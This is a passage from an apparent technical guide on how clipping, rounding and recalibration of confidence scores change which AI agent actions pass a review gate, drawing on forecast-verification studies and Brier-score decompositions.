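These percentages are changes in the whole Brier score, so they combine lost resolution with any miscalibration that the midpoints introduce. Replacing each midpoint with the bin's observed frequency would remove that miscalibration. Friedman and colleagues tried replacing the midpoint with the bin's average forecast, and their findings held. The study provides less evidence about fine rounding, because 74% of the forecasts were already multiples of five percentage points.

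### Limits that do no harm

Some limits exist only to keep the arithmetic finite. In *When Do Language Models Add Value*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combine forecasts from language models with forecasts from markets and crowds. They clip probabilities to at least one in a million away from 0 and 1 when computing log-odds and log loss, but not when computing the Brier score, which doesn't need it. Friedman and colleagues likewise changed forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99 only for the logarithmic score. Such forecasts made up 19% of their data, so making the same change before a gate would have affected many cases.

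The limit affects the log loss. A completely confident miss has a log loss of 13.8 with a limit of one in a million and 4.6 with a limit of one in a hundred. Two teams that use different limits can't compare their log losses if either has such misses.

A clipping limit of one in a million, which caps scores at 0.999999, is usually harmless to a gate because nobody sets a threshold above that cap. If the scores are calibrated, the cases it merges also differ in accuracy by less than one in a million. But an overconfident model may give a large share of its answers scores above the cap. Some of these answers may be right 99% of the time and others 90%, and clipping would then merge cases that the gate needs to separate. Before calling a limit harmless, an engineer should count the cases beyond it and check whether their accuracy varies.

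Tiwari and colleagues also clip their weighted combination of forecasts to between 0 and 1 before recalibrating it, because it can fall outside that range. Results of 1.02 and 1.10 both become 1, so the difference between them is lost before recalibration. A gate's score doesn't have to be a probability, so a gate could use the unclipped number.

### A ceiling that adds information

A fixed ceiling can merge cases with different scores, but it can't separate cases with equal scores. A ceiling that also depends on another feature of the case can separate them, just as recalibrating by type of action separated lookups from refunds.

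Kim, Yi and Seo (2026), in *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting*, built one into a neural network that forecasts freezing on leaves at 19 stations in South Korea, for each of the next 12 hours. Leaves can be several degrees colder than the air on clear, still nights. The module estimates the leaf temperature *T* in °C from the physics of heat loss and a learned correction, then computes the probability of freezing as

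*P* = σ(*u*) × σ(−*T* ÷ δ)

Here *u* is the log-odds from the rest of the network, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns log-odds into a probability, and δ is a learned scale of a little over 1 °C. The first factor is never more than 1, so the second is a ceiling on the probability. The ceiling is 0.12 when the predicted leaf temperature is 2δ above freezing and 0.88 when it is 2δ below. Two hours at those temperatures, both with a first factor of 0.90, therefore have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.79.

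In the 2025–2026 season, without leaf-sensor data as input, the module cut the Brier score from 0.1289 to 0.1053. The share of alarms issued for hours when the leaves stayed at 2 °C or warmer fell from 8.7% to 5.1%. Some of the Brier score gain may come from better calibration, because the training gave extra weight to the rarer freezing hours, which tends to push probabilities too high. The critical success index, which divides correct alarms by the sum of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, is more informative here. It rose from 0.496 to 0.516, and a shift in the scores alone can't easily explain the rise, because the researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each model on earlier data.

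The ceiling also suppressed some correct alarms. Of the cases where leaves went from unfrozen to frozen, the network detected 69% with the module and 80% without it. Because the network was trained with the ceiling in place, the results don't show what adding one to an already trained model would do.

One bot maker in the spring survey describes a simpler version, in which the bot starts from a base rate for the type of question and limits how far the language model can move the forecast from it. Similarly, the refund shop could cap scores at 0.70 for accounts opened that week. This would improve the gate only if refunds to new accounts go wrong more often than other refunds with the same score.

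The formula multiplies each score by the ceiling, so different scores at the same leaf temperature stay different. Clipping at the ceiling would make all the scores above it equal.

### Keeping the original score for the gate

The fix for a hard-coded ceiling is to store the original score, use it in the gate, and clip only the copy used for log loss or display. In the kettle case, the gate would use 0.98 and the dashboard would show 0.95. This change is safe for an "at least" gate with a threshold no higher than the ceiling, because the same cases pass as before. The owner can once again set a threshold above the ceiling.

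Undoing rounding takes more care because it changes which cases pass. A gate set at 0.90 that received scores rounded to tenths passed cases that originally scored 0.85 or higher. Once it receives the original scores, more cases will go to review unless the owner lowers the threshold to 0.85.

Saving a score as a 32-bit floating-point number can also merge the most confident cases, because the format has no values between about 0.99999994 and 1. Storing the log-odds instead avoids this.

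If another team's system accepts no score above 0.95, the engineer can compress the top of the scale instead of cutting it off, for example by replacing each score *s* above 0.90 with 0.90 + (*s* − 0.90) ÷ 2. Scores of 0.96 and 0.98 become 0.93 and 0.94, and a gate at 0.935 gives the same results as a gate at 0.97 did on the original scores.

None of this helps if the prompt or the model's interface imposes the limit, because the system never had the original score. The engineer has to remove the instruction from the prompt and clip the displayed copy in code, or request a longer list of tokens if the interface allows it.

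## Temperature scaling and other recalibration

Recalibration fits a curve to past cases with known outcomes and uses it to replace the old scores, whereas an engineer chooses a ceiling or a rounding step without looking at outcomes. This makes recalibration easier to trust, but it can still remove information a gate needs. Some curves map different scores to the same value, and temperature scaling, a common method, can change which of two cases scores higher when a model chooses among many options.

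*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites papers on Platt scaling (1999), histogram binning (2001), isotonic regression (2002) and temperature scaling (2017). All four methods come from work on classifiers, and developers now apply them to language models' stated probabilities.

### Temperature and Platt scaling of a yes-or-no score

For a single yes-or-no score *p*, both methods work on the log-odds, logit(*p*), and turn the result back into a probability with the logistic function σ:

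- Temperature scaling: new score = σ(logit(*p*) ÷ *T*)
- Platt scaling: new score = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*)

An optimizer fits *T* by minimizing log loss on labelled cases held out from training. Platt scaling is a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds alone.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with slope *a* = 1/*T* and intercept *b* = 0, so it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It can correct scores that are too far from 0.5 or too close to it on both sides, but not scores that are too low everywhere. Suppose half of the cases scored 0.30 are right. Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.85 moves 0.30 to 0.50. Temperature scaling can bring 0.30 close to 0.50 only by pushing every other score close to 0.50 too.

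If the slope *a* is positive, a higher *p* always gives a higher new score, so AUROC and resolution stay the same and only the threshold has to change. A negative slope reverses the order. With few labelled cases, fitting the curve to a weak score can produce a negative slope by chance, so the engineer should check the sign before deploying the curve.

After recalibration, the gate's owner can either convert the threshold to the new scale or leave it unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the fitted curve has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.5. To keep the same decisions, the owner applies the curve to the threshold, which gives 0.779. To make the threshold mean a 90% chance of being right, the owner leaves it at 0.90. A case then needs an original score of 0.967 to pass, so more cases go to review. Either choice can be sensible, but an owner who deploys the curve without deciding gets the second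 by default.

Rounding scores after recalibration can still erase their order. A temperature of 0.5, which suits an underconfident model, turns 0.98 into 0.9996 and 0.99 into 0.9999. The original scores differ at two decimal places, but the new ones both round to 1.00.

### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The usual algorithm sorts the labelled cases by score and gives each its outcome, 1 or 0, as a starting value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until the values never fall.

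| Original score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| New score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The eight original scores have become four, so a gate that could pass any number of these cases from one to eight can now pass only two, five, seven or all eight. The top step's value of 1 is based on two cases. Implementations commonly give that value to any later case that scores above 0.97, so the method adds its own ceiling.

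Isotonic regression's AUROC on the cases used for fitting overstates how well it ranks. Here, AUROC rises from 0.73 for the original scores to 0.83 for the new ones because the algorithm turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count as half. It uses the outcomes to do this, so engineers have to test whether the ranking has improved on other cases.

Histogram binning fixes the edges of the steps in advance. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 300 scored 0.96 and 200 scored 0.995. With ten equal bins, both groups fall in the top bin and get its observed frequency, 0.974. This is the same merge that the ceiling of 0.95 made, and it harms a strict gate in the same way. The ceiling left a small calibration error, but after binning the ECE is zero, so a calibration dashboard shows no sign of the loss.

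Binning can also reverse the order of neighbouring bins. If the model's true accuracy is 85% in one bin and 88% in the next, and the engineer has 50 labelled cases for each, the lower bin will have the higher measured accuracy more than a quarter of the time. With 500 cases in each, this still happens about 8% of the time. Isotonic regression would pool two such bins instead of swapping them.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, are inconsistent about histogram binning. They first list it, with isotonic regression, among the changes that preserve order and so leave the accepted cases the same. A few paragraphs later they advise against it because it destroys the order within each bin, which makes the choice among tied cases effectively random. For a gate, the later passage is right. They also cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues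 in which binning consistently lowered AUROC.

### When temperature scaling changes the order

An agent that picks one of ten tools produces ten logits, one for each tool, and the confidence score is usually the probability of the top one. Temperature scaling divides all ten logits by *T* before converting them:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ ÷ *T*)

The top tool stays on top. (Developers also call the randomness setting of a language model its temperature, and the formula is the same, but recalibration changes only the score and not the choice.) If *d*ⱼ is the distance in logits from the top option to rival *j*, the score is

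1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−*d*ⱼ ÷ *T*))

With one rival, this reduces to the yes-or-no formula. With several, the score depends on both how many rivals there are and how close they are, and the temperature changes how much each matters.

Suppose that in case A one rival class is 1 logit behind the top class and the other eight are too far behind to matter. In case B all nine rivals are 3.3 logits behind. At *T* = 1, the sum of e^(−gap/*T*) over the rivals is e^−1 = 0.37 for A and 9 × e^−3.3 = 0.33 for B, so B has a slightly higher score. At *T* = 3 the sums are 0.72 and 3.0, so A has a much higher score.

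| | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3, applied to all ten logits | *T* = 3, applied to the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Case B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

At very low temperatures, the score ranks cases by the distance to the nearest rival, which favours B, while at very high temperatures it ranks them by the average distance to all rivals, which favours A.

The new order helps only if the cases it ranks higher are right more often. Fitting minimizes log loss over all cases, which doesn't test this directly. Suppose the agent makes 500 choices like A, of which 70% are right, and 500 like B, of which 80% are right. At *T* = 1, a gate at 0.74 passes only the B cases, with 100 errors. At *T* = 3, a gate at 0.40 passes only the A cases, with 150 errors, and no threshold can pass B without A. AUROC falls from 0.57 to 0.43, but resolution stays the same because the two groups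 still have different scores. If the A cases had been right 80% of the time and the B cases 70%, the same change in temperature would have reduced the gate's errors from 150 to 100.

Rabanser and Papernot give a three-option example of such a swap. A and B have equal scores only at a temperature of about 1.05, but their order is reversed at every higher temperature. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many pairs cross somewhere between 1 and the fitted temperature, and counting them requires data. Rabanser and Papernot understate the effect when they argue that swaps are very rare because two cases have equal scores only at isolated temperatures.

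An interface that returns only the top five options omits five of the nine alternatives to B. A system that applies *T* = 3 to the returned options therefore computes a score of 0.43 instead of 0.25.

An engineer can keep the order of cases unchanged by taking the top probability first and then rescaling it as a yes-or-no score, as in the last column of the table. This also prevents rescaling from improving the order, so an engineer with enough labelled cases should compare both versions at the gate's coverage.

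### Experiments on ranking and review

Researchers disagreed for some years about whether calibration helps a model decide when to abstain. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that it can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve it. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the disagreement to the type of calibration and its effect on the ranking.

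They compare the ranking with a perfect one, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a model is right in a share *a* of all cases, perfect ordering gives an accuracy of 1 at any coverage *c* up to *a*, and *a* ÷ *c* above that. In the refund shop, *a* is 0.81. At 60% coverage, all the refunds the shop paid would be correct under perfect ordering, but with its current gate 90% are, so the gap is 0.10. They average this gap over all levels of coverage to get a single score, where lower is better.

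*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports the results, averaged over five training runs, for three networks that sort photographs into 100 categories.

| Network | Gap before | Gap after temperature scaling | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
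| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.050 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. With 100 categories, it had many chances to reorder cases, so this result is good evidence that the net effect of reordering is usually small. Many cases may still have changed places, because helpful and harmful swaps can cancel out, and an average over all levels of coverage can hide a change at one of them. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks did reduce the gap, to 0.065 for the small network and 0.026 for ResNet-18.

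Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller test on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling again lowered the ECE but didn't change the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), a network marks the blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and a rule refers the most uncertain pixels to a person for checking. Maganti measured uncertainty by how much the prediction varied over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off, and separately by how much it varied over six rotated or mirrored copies of the image. Temperature scaling, with fitted temperatures of 1.20 and 1.35, left the AUROC for finding wrong pixels unchanged at 0.722 with the first measure and 0.881 with the second. Review removed no more errors than it did before scaling.

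The expected calibration error (ECE) got slightly worse, from 0.035 to 0.043 and 0.039. It was already low, and Maganti fitted the temperatures on only four images. Other figures in the paper show a change closer to zero, so it is safest to conclude only that calibration didn't improve.

The AUROC was almost bound to stay the same, because Maganti's rules rank pixels mainly by the variation between runs, and the temperature acts on a separate number, the final probability. But one of the three rules multiplies the variation by a term that depends on the probability, so changing the temperature can reorder the pixels under that rule, even for a yes-or-no score.

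The same applies to any gate that combines the score with another quantity. Suppose the shop ranks refunds by expected loss, the chance of error times the amount. A $60 refund scored 0.96 has an expected loss of $2.40, and a $20 refund scored 0.87 has one of $2.60. After temperature scaling with *T* = 2, the expected losses are about $10.20 and $5.60, so the $60 refund now ranks as riskier. A bad temperature can therefore put the refunds in the wrong order.

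### Recalibrating language model forecasts

The clearest figures for language models come from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed seven models results from experiments related to a hypothesis, then asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. One such hypothesis might be that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain line of cancer cells. The 6,000 test hypotheses came from three fields, and half were true. Three of the models, called Ibis0, were versions of the open model Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on this task.

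The researchers fitted Platt scaling separately in each field. They split the cases at random into two halves and applied the curve fitted on each half to the other, so that no case was rescaled with a curve fitted on it. The table gives each value before and after scaling.

| Model | Reliability term | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.110 → 0.004 | 0.025 → 0.021 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
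| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.083 → 0.002 | 0.034 → 0.036 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.083 → 0.001 | 0.043 → 0.045 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.079 → 0.002 | 0.050 → 0.051 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.002 → 0.001 | 0.058 → 0.057 | 0.773 → 0.772 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.045 → 0.044 | 0.733 → 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.008 → 0.001 | 0.079 → 0.080 | 0.820 → 0.819 |

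The Murphy decomposition predicts this pattern. Recalibration can't add resolution, but the measured resolution rose slightly because Igoe and colleagues computed it over ten fixed bins, and some forecasts crossed a bin edge when the curve moved them. AUROC shifted slightly because the two halves had different curves, which can change how cases from one half rank against cases from the other.

Recalibration improved the Brier scores a great deal. Before it, the four models without special training did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. Their probabilities were too low on the whole, and correcting that requires Platt scaling's intercept. Afterwards GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.2055 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.1997, both slightly better than the Ibis0 model that reasons before answering, which scored 0.2062 after the same recalibration. Fitting two numbers per field was enough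 to eliminate the difference from that model, but not the difference from the Ibis0 classifier, which scored 0.171 and had far more resolution.

A gate's owner would have gained less than these Brier scores suggest, because within one field and one fitted curve the thresholds still select the same groups of hypotheses. But the owner can now set a threshold of 0.90 and expect hypotheses scored at that level to be correct roughly 90% of the time.

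Igoe and colleagues stress that the curve needs labelled cases from the same field and may fail if the cases change. Recalibration did fail in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which used forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved it by 6.6%.

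Platt scaling also made related forecasts contradict each other more. Violations of the rule that a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one grew by 5%, and violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 1 grew by 28%. A slope above 1 could have caused the first increase. If a model gives 0.55 to the broader event and 0.65 to the narrower one, a slope of 1.5 widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14. Such a slope often suits an average of several forecasts, which tends to be too cautious, but it can make a single forecast overconfident. Dai and colleagues describe the AIA Forecaster, a 2025 system, as using both averaging and traditional recalibration. An engineer who reuses its recalibration curve on single forecasts would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

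Dai and colleagues built a recalibrator from a small language model. It takes the question and the original forecast as input and outputs a distribution over the event's probability, whose mean becomes the new forecast. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions from two forecasting platforms, using the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts, and tested it on 1,614 later questions. It generally gave better calibration and discrimination than the traditional methods. Because it uses the question, it can separate cases with the same original forecast, as the earlier recalibrator could by using the type of action. Its output is effectively a new confidence score, so a gate's owner has to choose a new threshold.

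### Choosing a method

None of these experiments compared the methods at different amounts of labelled data, so the advice here is based on sampling error. Suppose there are 200 labelled cases, about 90% of them right. If they are split into ten bins of 20, the observed frequency in each bin has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. If all 200 are used to estimate one intercept, the standard error is about 2 points. Curves with one or two parameters give more precise estimates from few cases because they assume a shape, but the estimates are wrong if the shape is wrong.

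| Labelled cases from the gate's own work | Method |
|---|---|
| None, or only from another task or model | No recalibration |
| A few hundred | Temperature scaling if the errors are symmetrical around 0.5, otherwise Platt scaling |
| Several thousand | Platt scaling, or isotonic regression if Platt scaling leaves a clear misfit on separate test cases |

Histogram binning is rarely the best choice for a gate. An engineer who needs it, for instance because reports must use fixed categories, should put the narrowest bins around the threshold. A strict gate needs many cases in those bins. Concluding with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the cases in a bin are wrong takes about 300 cases with no errors.

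After fitting, the engineer should run a separate set of cases through the curve and count the ties:

1. Count the distinct scores before and after. Temperature and Platt scaling of a yes-or-no score should leave the number unchanged.
2. Find the largest group with the same new score, as a share of all cases.
3. List the levels of coverage that the gate can still reach, and look at the steps on either side of the one it uses now.
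4. In each tied group near the threshold, compare how often the cases with higher and lower original scores were right.

In the binned example of 1,000 actions, the largest group holds half of all cases, so the gate's coverage jumps from 0% to 50%. In the fourth check, 99.5% of the actions that scored 0.995 were right, compared with 96% of those that scored 0.96, so this tie hides a difference the gate could have used.

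Rabanser and Papernot suggest adding a little random noise to break ties. This lets the owner choose any coverage, but it can't recover the lost order. Picking 200 of the 500 tied actions at random gives about five expected errors. Breaking the tie by the original score gives one expected error and requires only an extra column in the log.

If the owner chose the threshold by counting errors among past cases, the gate should keep using the original score. A strictly increasing recalibration curve would at best leave the gate's decisions unchanged, and the threshold would have to change with every refit. People who read the score can still see a recalibrated copy. The gate needs the recalibrated score when its threshold is meant as a probability, when it multiplies that probability by an amount of money, or when it applies one threshold to scores from several models. In the last case, each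 model needs its own curve, and the engineer should recheck the order of the pooled cases, because separate curves can change it.

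## Checking logged scores as weather services check forecasts

If a log holds the original score, the changed score and the outcome of each case, an engineer can measure how changing the scores affected a gate. Weather services have done this kind of check, called forecast verification, for decades. They publish probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained.

Meteorologists usually report several measures together. Murphy and Wilks (1998), in *A case study of the use of statistical models in forecast verification*, criticize the habit of computing only one or a few numbers because it discards much of the information about forecast quality. *Forecast verification* lists nine attributes that Murphy distinguished, including reliability, resolution and sharpness (the tendency to state extreme probabilities).

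Reliability and resolution need separate measures because, as Zhu and Ebert write, "resolution cannot be improved by statistically correcting the forecasts". An owner who sees only a worse Brier score can't tell whether to refit the calibration curve or look for a better signal.

### Three diagrams

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers: The triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends three diagrams side by side: a reliability diagram for calibration, a ROC curve for discrimination and a Murphy curve for the loss at every threshold. The earlier example of 1,000 actions shows how the diagrams differ. Its original scores of 0.50, 0.80, 0.96 and 0.995 were all calibrated, and the two changes were capping scores at 0.95 and temperature scaling with *T* = 2.

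A reliability diagram plots the share of cases that were right at each score, so calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. A histogram below it shows how many cases received each score. With the ceiling, the two highest points merge into one at 0.95, only 0.024 above the diagonal. The change is easier to see in the histogram, which has 500 cases at 0.95 and none above it. A floor produces a similar spike at the low end. Temperature scaling moves the points only sideways, such as from 0.96 to 0.83, and makes the curve steeper than the diagonal.

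A ROC curve plots the share of right actions that pass a gate against the share of wrong actions that pass, at each threshold. With the original scores, a gate at 0.99 passes 24% of the right actions and 0.6% of the wrong ones, and a gate at 0.96 passes 59% of the right actions and 7.5% of the wrong ones. The ceiling removes the first point and leaves a straight line from the origin to the second. A floor removes points at the other end of the curve. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score doesn't change the curve, so you can't tell from the curve that a gate left at 0.99 has stopped passing anything.

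Dimitriadis and colleagues advise drawing the ROC curve after isotonic regression, which removes the dents that appear where higher-scored predictions are right less often than lower-scored ones. Anyone auditing a gate should also draw the original curve, because the gate still uses the original ranking.

A Murphy curve plots the average loss at each threshold θ. Passing a wrong action adds a loss of 2θ, holding back a right one adds 2(1 − θ), and correct decisions add none. At a threshold of 0.99, passing a wrong action therefore counts 99 times as much as holding back a right one. The area under the curve equals the Brier score.

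In the example, the ceiling raises the loss at 0.99 from 0.0145 to 0.0165. The loss curves with and without the ceiling differ only between 0.95 and 0.995, and this gap accounts for the whole 0.0004 difference in the Brier score. Temperature scaling raises the loss over a much wider range, between 0.67 and 0.80 and between 0.83 and 0.995.

Two Murphy curves can also cross. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but Dublin's had the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30. Someone who acts on a 20% chance of a flare should therefore prefer Dublin's forecasts, even though their Brier score is worse.

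### What a check of rain forecasts revealed

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) is a good model for an audit. The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, gave the chance of rain on its website for the same day and each of the next nine days. Nobody archived these forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them daily from November 2004 to January 2006. They started with one city in each state and dropped eight whose weather station was too far away or at too different a height, leaving 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts. They then compared the forecasts with rain records for the same daytime hours.

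For each stated probability *f*, issued *N* times, they calculated a range that would contain the observed frequency 99% of the time if the forecasts were calibrated:

*f* ± 2.576 × √(*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *N*)

They left out any value with fewer than 40 forecasts.

Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. The website gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained in only 5.5% of those cases, which is outside the formula's allowed range of 18.5% to 21.5%. Relabelling these forecasts as 5.5% would have cut the same-day Brier score from 0.095 to about 0.089.

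Bickel and Kim traced the problem to an editing tool. The company's forecasters edited probabilities by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that fitted the new description. A forecast counted as dry up to a 29% chance of rain, and the tool appeared to treat all dry values as nearly equivalent. If it gave the same value to days with different chances of rain, relabelling that value can't separate those days again.

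The histogram exposed another oddity. The table shows how often the website used each value on the same day and eight days ahead.

| Chance of rain | Same day | Eight days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,316 | 3,395 |
| 10% | 2,469 | 3,271 |
| 20% | 4,930 | 2,907 |
| 30% | 2,065 | 1,810 |
| 40% | 799 | 1,255 |
| 50% | 909 | 95 |
| 60% | 602 | 4,082 |
| 70% | 234 | 0 |
| 80% | 606 | 0 |
| 90% | 175 | 0 |
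| 100% | 233 | 0 |

Forecasters rarely edited anything more than six days ahead, so the right-hand column is mostly unedited computer output. These forecasts were almost never 50%, were 60% in nearly a quarter of cases, and were never higher than 60%. Their Brier score was 12% worse than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) later examined 12.8 million forecasts from three providers and reported that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided 50% because it believed people would take that to mean it didn't know. But rain fell in only about 22% of the periods, so a 50% chance was a strong warning, and Bickel and colleagues concluded that the policy made the forecasts worse. An engineer who finds a gap or a pile in a gate's histogram should look for a similar rule added for human readers.

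The later study also found that when The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it gave 80%. Another provider, CustomWeather, issued forecasts in steps of one percentage point. Rain was usually more frequent at each value than at the one below, so rounding to tens would have removed information. Detecting this took about half a million forecasts per provider for each day of lead time, far more than most gates will ever log.

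### Recording and comparing the scores

For each case, a gate's log should contain:

- the original score at full precision, before any clamp, rounding or recalibration;
- the score that the gate received;
- the threshold, the code version and the gate's decision;
- the type of action;
- the outcome, and how the company learned it.

If a model call fails to return a score, the log should record a special marker instead of a zero. Bickel and colleagues met this problem with the US National Weather Service, whose website didn't display a 0% chance of rain and usually didn't display 10% either. They had to assume a blank meant 0%.

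An engineer can then apply Siegert's method, described earlier, to the original and changed scores for the same cases. The method compares the Brier scores of the issued scores, the recalibrated scores and the base rate. The base rate's Brier score is the same for both sets, so any increase in the recalibrated Brier score after the change equals the resolution lost. In the example, the ceiling raises the recalibrated Brier score from 0.11052 to 0.11066, while temperature scaling leaves it unchanged. The engineer should also count the passes and errors at the gate's threshold.

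Siegert notes that the overall base rate is often a poor reference. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, he replaced the long-term average as the reference with a simple forecast based on the previous year. Resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 °C because the simple forecast already captured part of the information in the weather model's forecasts.

The equivalent for a gate is the base rate for each type of action. Suppose 500 database lookups are right 95% of the time and 500 refunds 75% of the time. A score that only reflects the type of action has a resolution of 0.01 against the overall base rate of 85%, but zero against the separate base rates, because it gives good and bad refunds the same value. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can exaggerate skill in this way, and recommends splitting them into similar groups large enough to give trustworthy results.

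### Bins that hide the change

Scores with many decimals rarely repeat, so the recalibration in Siegert's method needs a way to group them. The usual choice is ten equal bins, which can hide the change the check should detect. In the example, the top bin merges the same scores that the ceiling merges, so the measured resolution is 0.03241 both before and after the ceiling is applied, and the ceiling appears to lose no information.

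Stephenson and colleagues show that binning adds two terms to the Brier score. One is the variance of the scores within each bin. The other is twice their covariance with the outcomes, which is positive if higher scores within a bin are right more often:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance term

For the original scores in the example, the variance is 0.00015 and the covariance term is 0.00029. Stephenson and colleagues add the covariance term to resolution and subtract the variance, which recovers the information lost in binning and gives a *generalized resolution* of 0.03256. In their own data, 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, the three traditional terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score with very few bins.

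A negative reliability term in Siegert's subtraction also means that the bins have discarded useful differences. With ten bins, the term is negative because the original scores have a Brier score of 0.11052 and the binned, recalibrated ones have 0.11066. Siegert's remedy is to treat the original scores as already calibrated.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) propose CORP, a method that needs no choice of bins. It runs isotonic regression on the logged cases and uses the resulting steps as groups. The reliability and resolution terms, which they call miscalibration and discrimination, are then never negative and always add up correctly. A long flat step in the diagram indicates a range where the score separates cases poorly.

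The test used rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger. For one type of forecast, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked very different. The table compares forecasts from a leading European weather model with a statistically corrected version of them.

| | European model | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.266 | 0.232 |
| Miscalibration | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Discrimination | 0.044 | 0.030 |

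The correction improved the Brier score, but discrimination fell by almost a third. That fall could be due to chance, since the data covered only 86 days, but a team that tracked only the Brier score would not have known to investigate it.

CORP uses isotonic regression, which pools groups that are in the wrong order, so it would have hidden the reversal between 70% and 80% in The Weather Channel's forecasts. An auditor who uses CORP should therefore also plot the observed frequencies before pooling.

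In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied CORP to language models. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal state to predict whether a passage answers a question. For one model, two training methods produced classifiers with Brier scores of 0.088 and 0.106 (lower is better), even after the same kind of recalibration. Discrimination accounted for 0.015 of the gap and miscalibration for only 0.002, so further recalibration could have closed very little of it.

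### Small samples and intervals

Even if a score carries no information, chance makes some groups look better than others, and the formula counts this scatter as resolution. In *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), Bröcker warns that the usual calculation therefore overstates what recalibration could achieve.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured the effect with artificial forecasts whose true resolution was 0.0292. In 100 trials of 250 cases each, the usual formula overstated it by 0.0032 on average, or 11%. A correction by Ferro and Fricker reduced the average error to −0.0003. It subtracts the following amount from both the reliability term and the resolution, where *N* is the number of all cases, *n* the number in a group, and *r* and *w* the numbers of right and wrong cases in that group:

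(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *rw* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

It then adds *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) ÷ (*N* − 1) back to the resolution, where *ȳ* is the base rate. The sum leaves out groups with a single case.

The error grows with the number of groups, so it distorts comparisons of resolution before and after merging groups. Suppose 1,000 cases have 100 different scores, and 90% of the cases are right whatever the score. The measured resolution will be about 0.009. Rounding the scores to ten values will reduce it to about 0.001, which looks like a serious loss of information even though the original scores had no relation to which cases were right.

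Another option is to fit the recalibration on each half of the log and apply it to the other half, as Igoe and colleagues did. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend using either separate data or this kind of cross-fitting. Cross-fitting errs in the safer direction, because a curve fitted to limited data usually does a little worse on new cases than the ideal curve.

A bootstrap estimates how much the remaining difference could vary by chance. The engineer draws cases from the log at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the log, then computes its loss of resolution. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. Each sample must include both the original and changed scores for every case drawn, so that the random choice of cases affects both sets of scores.

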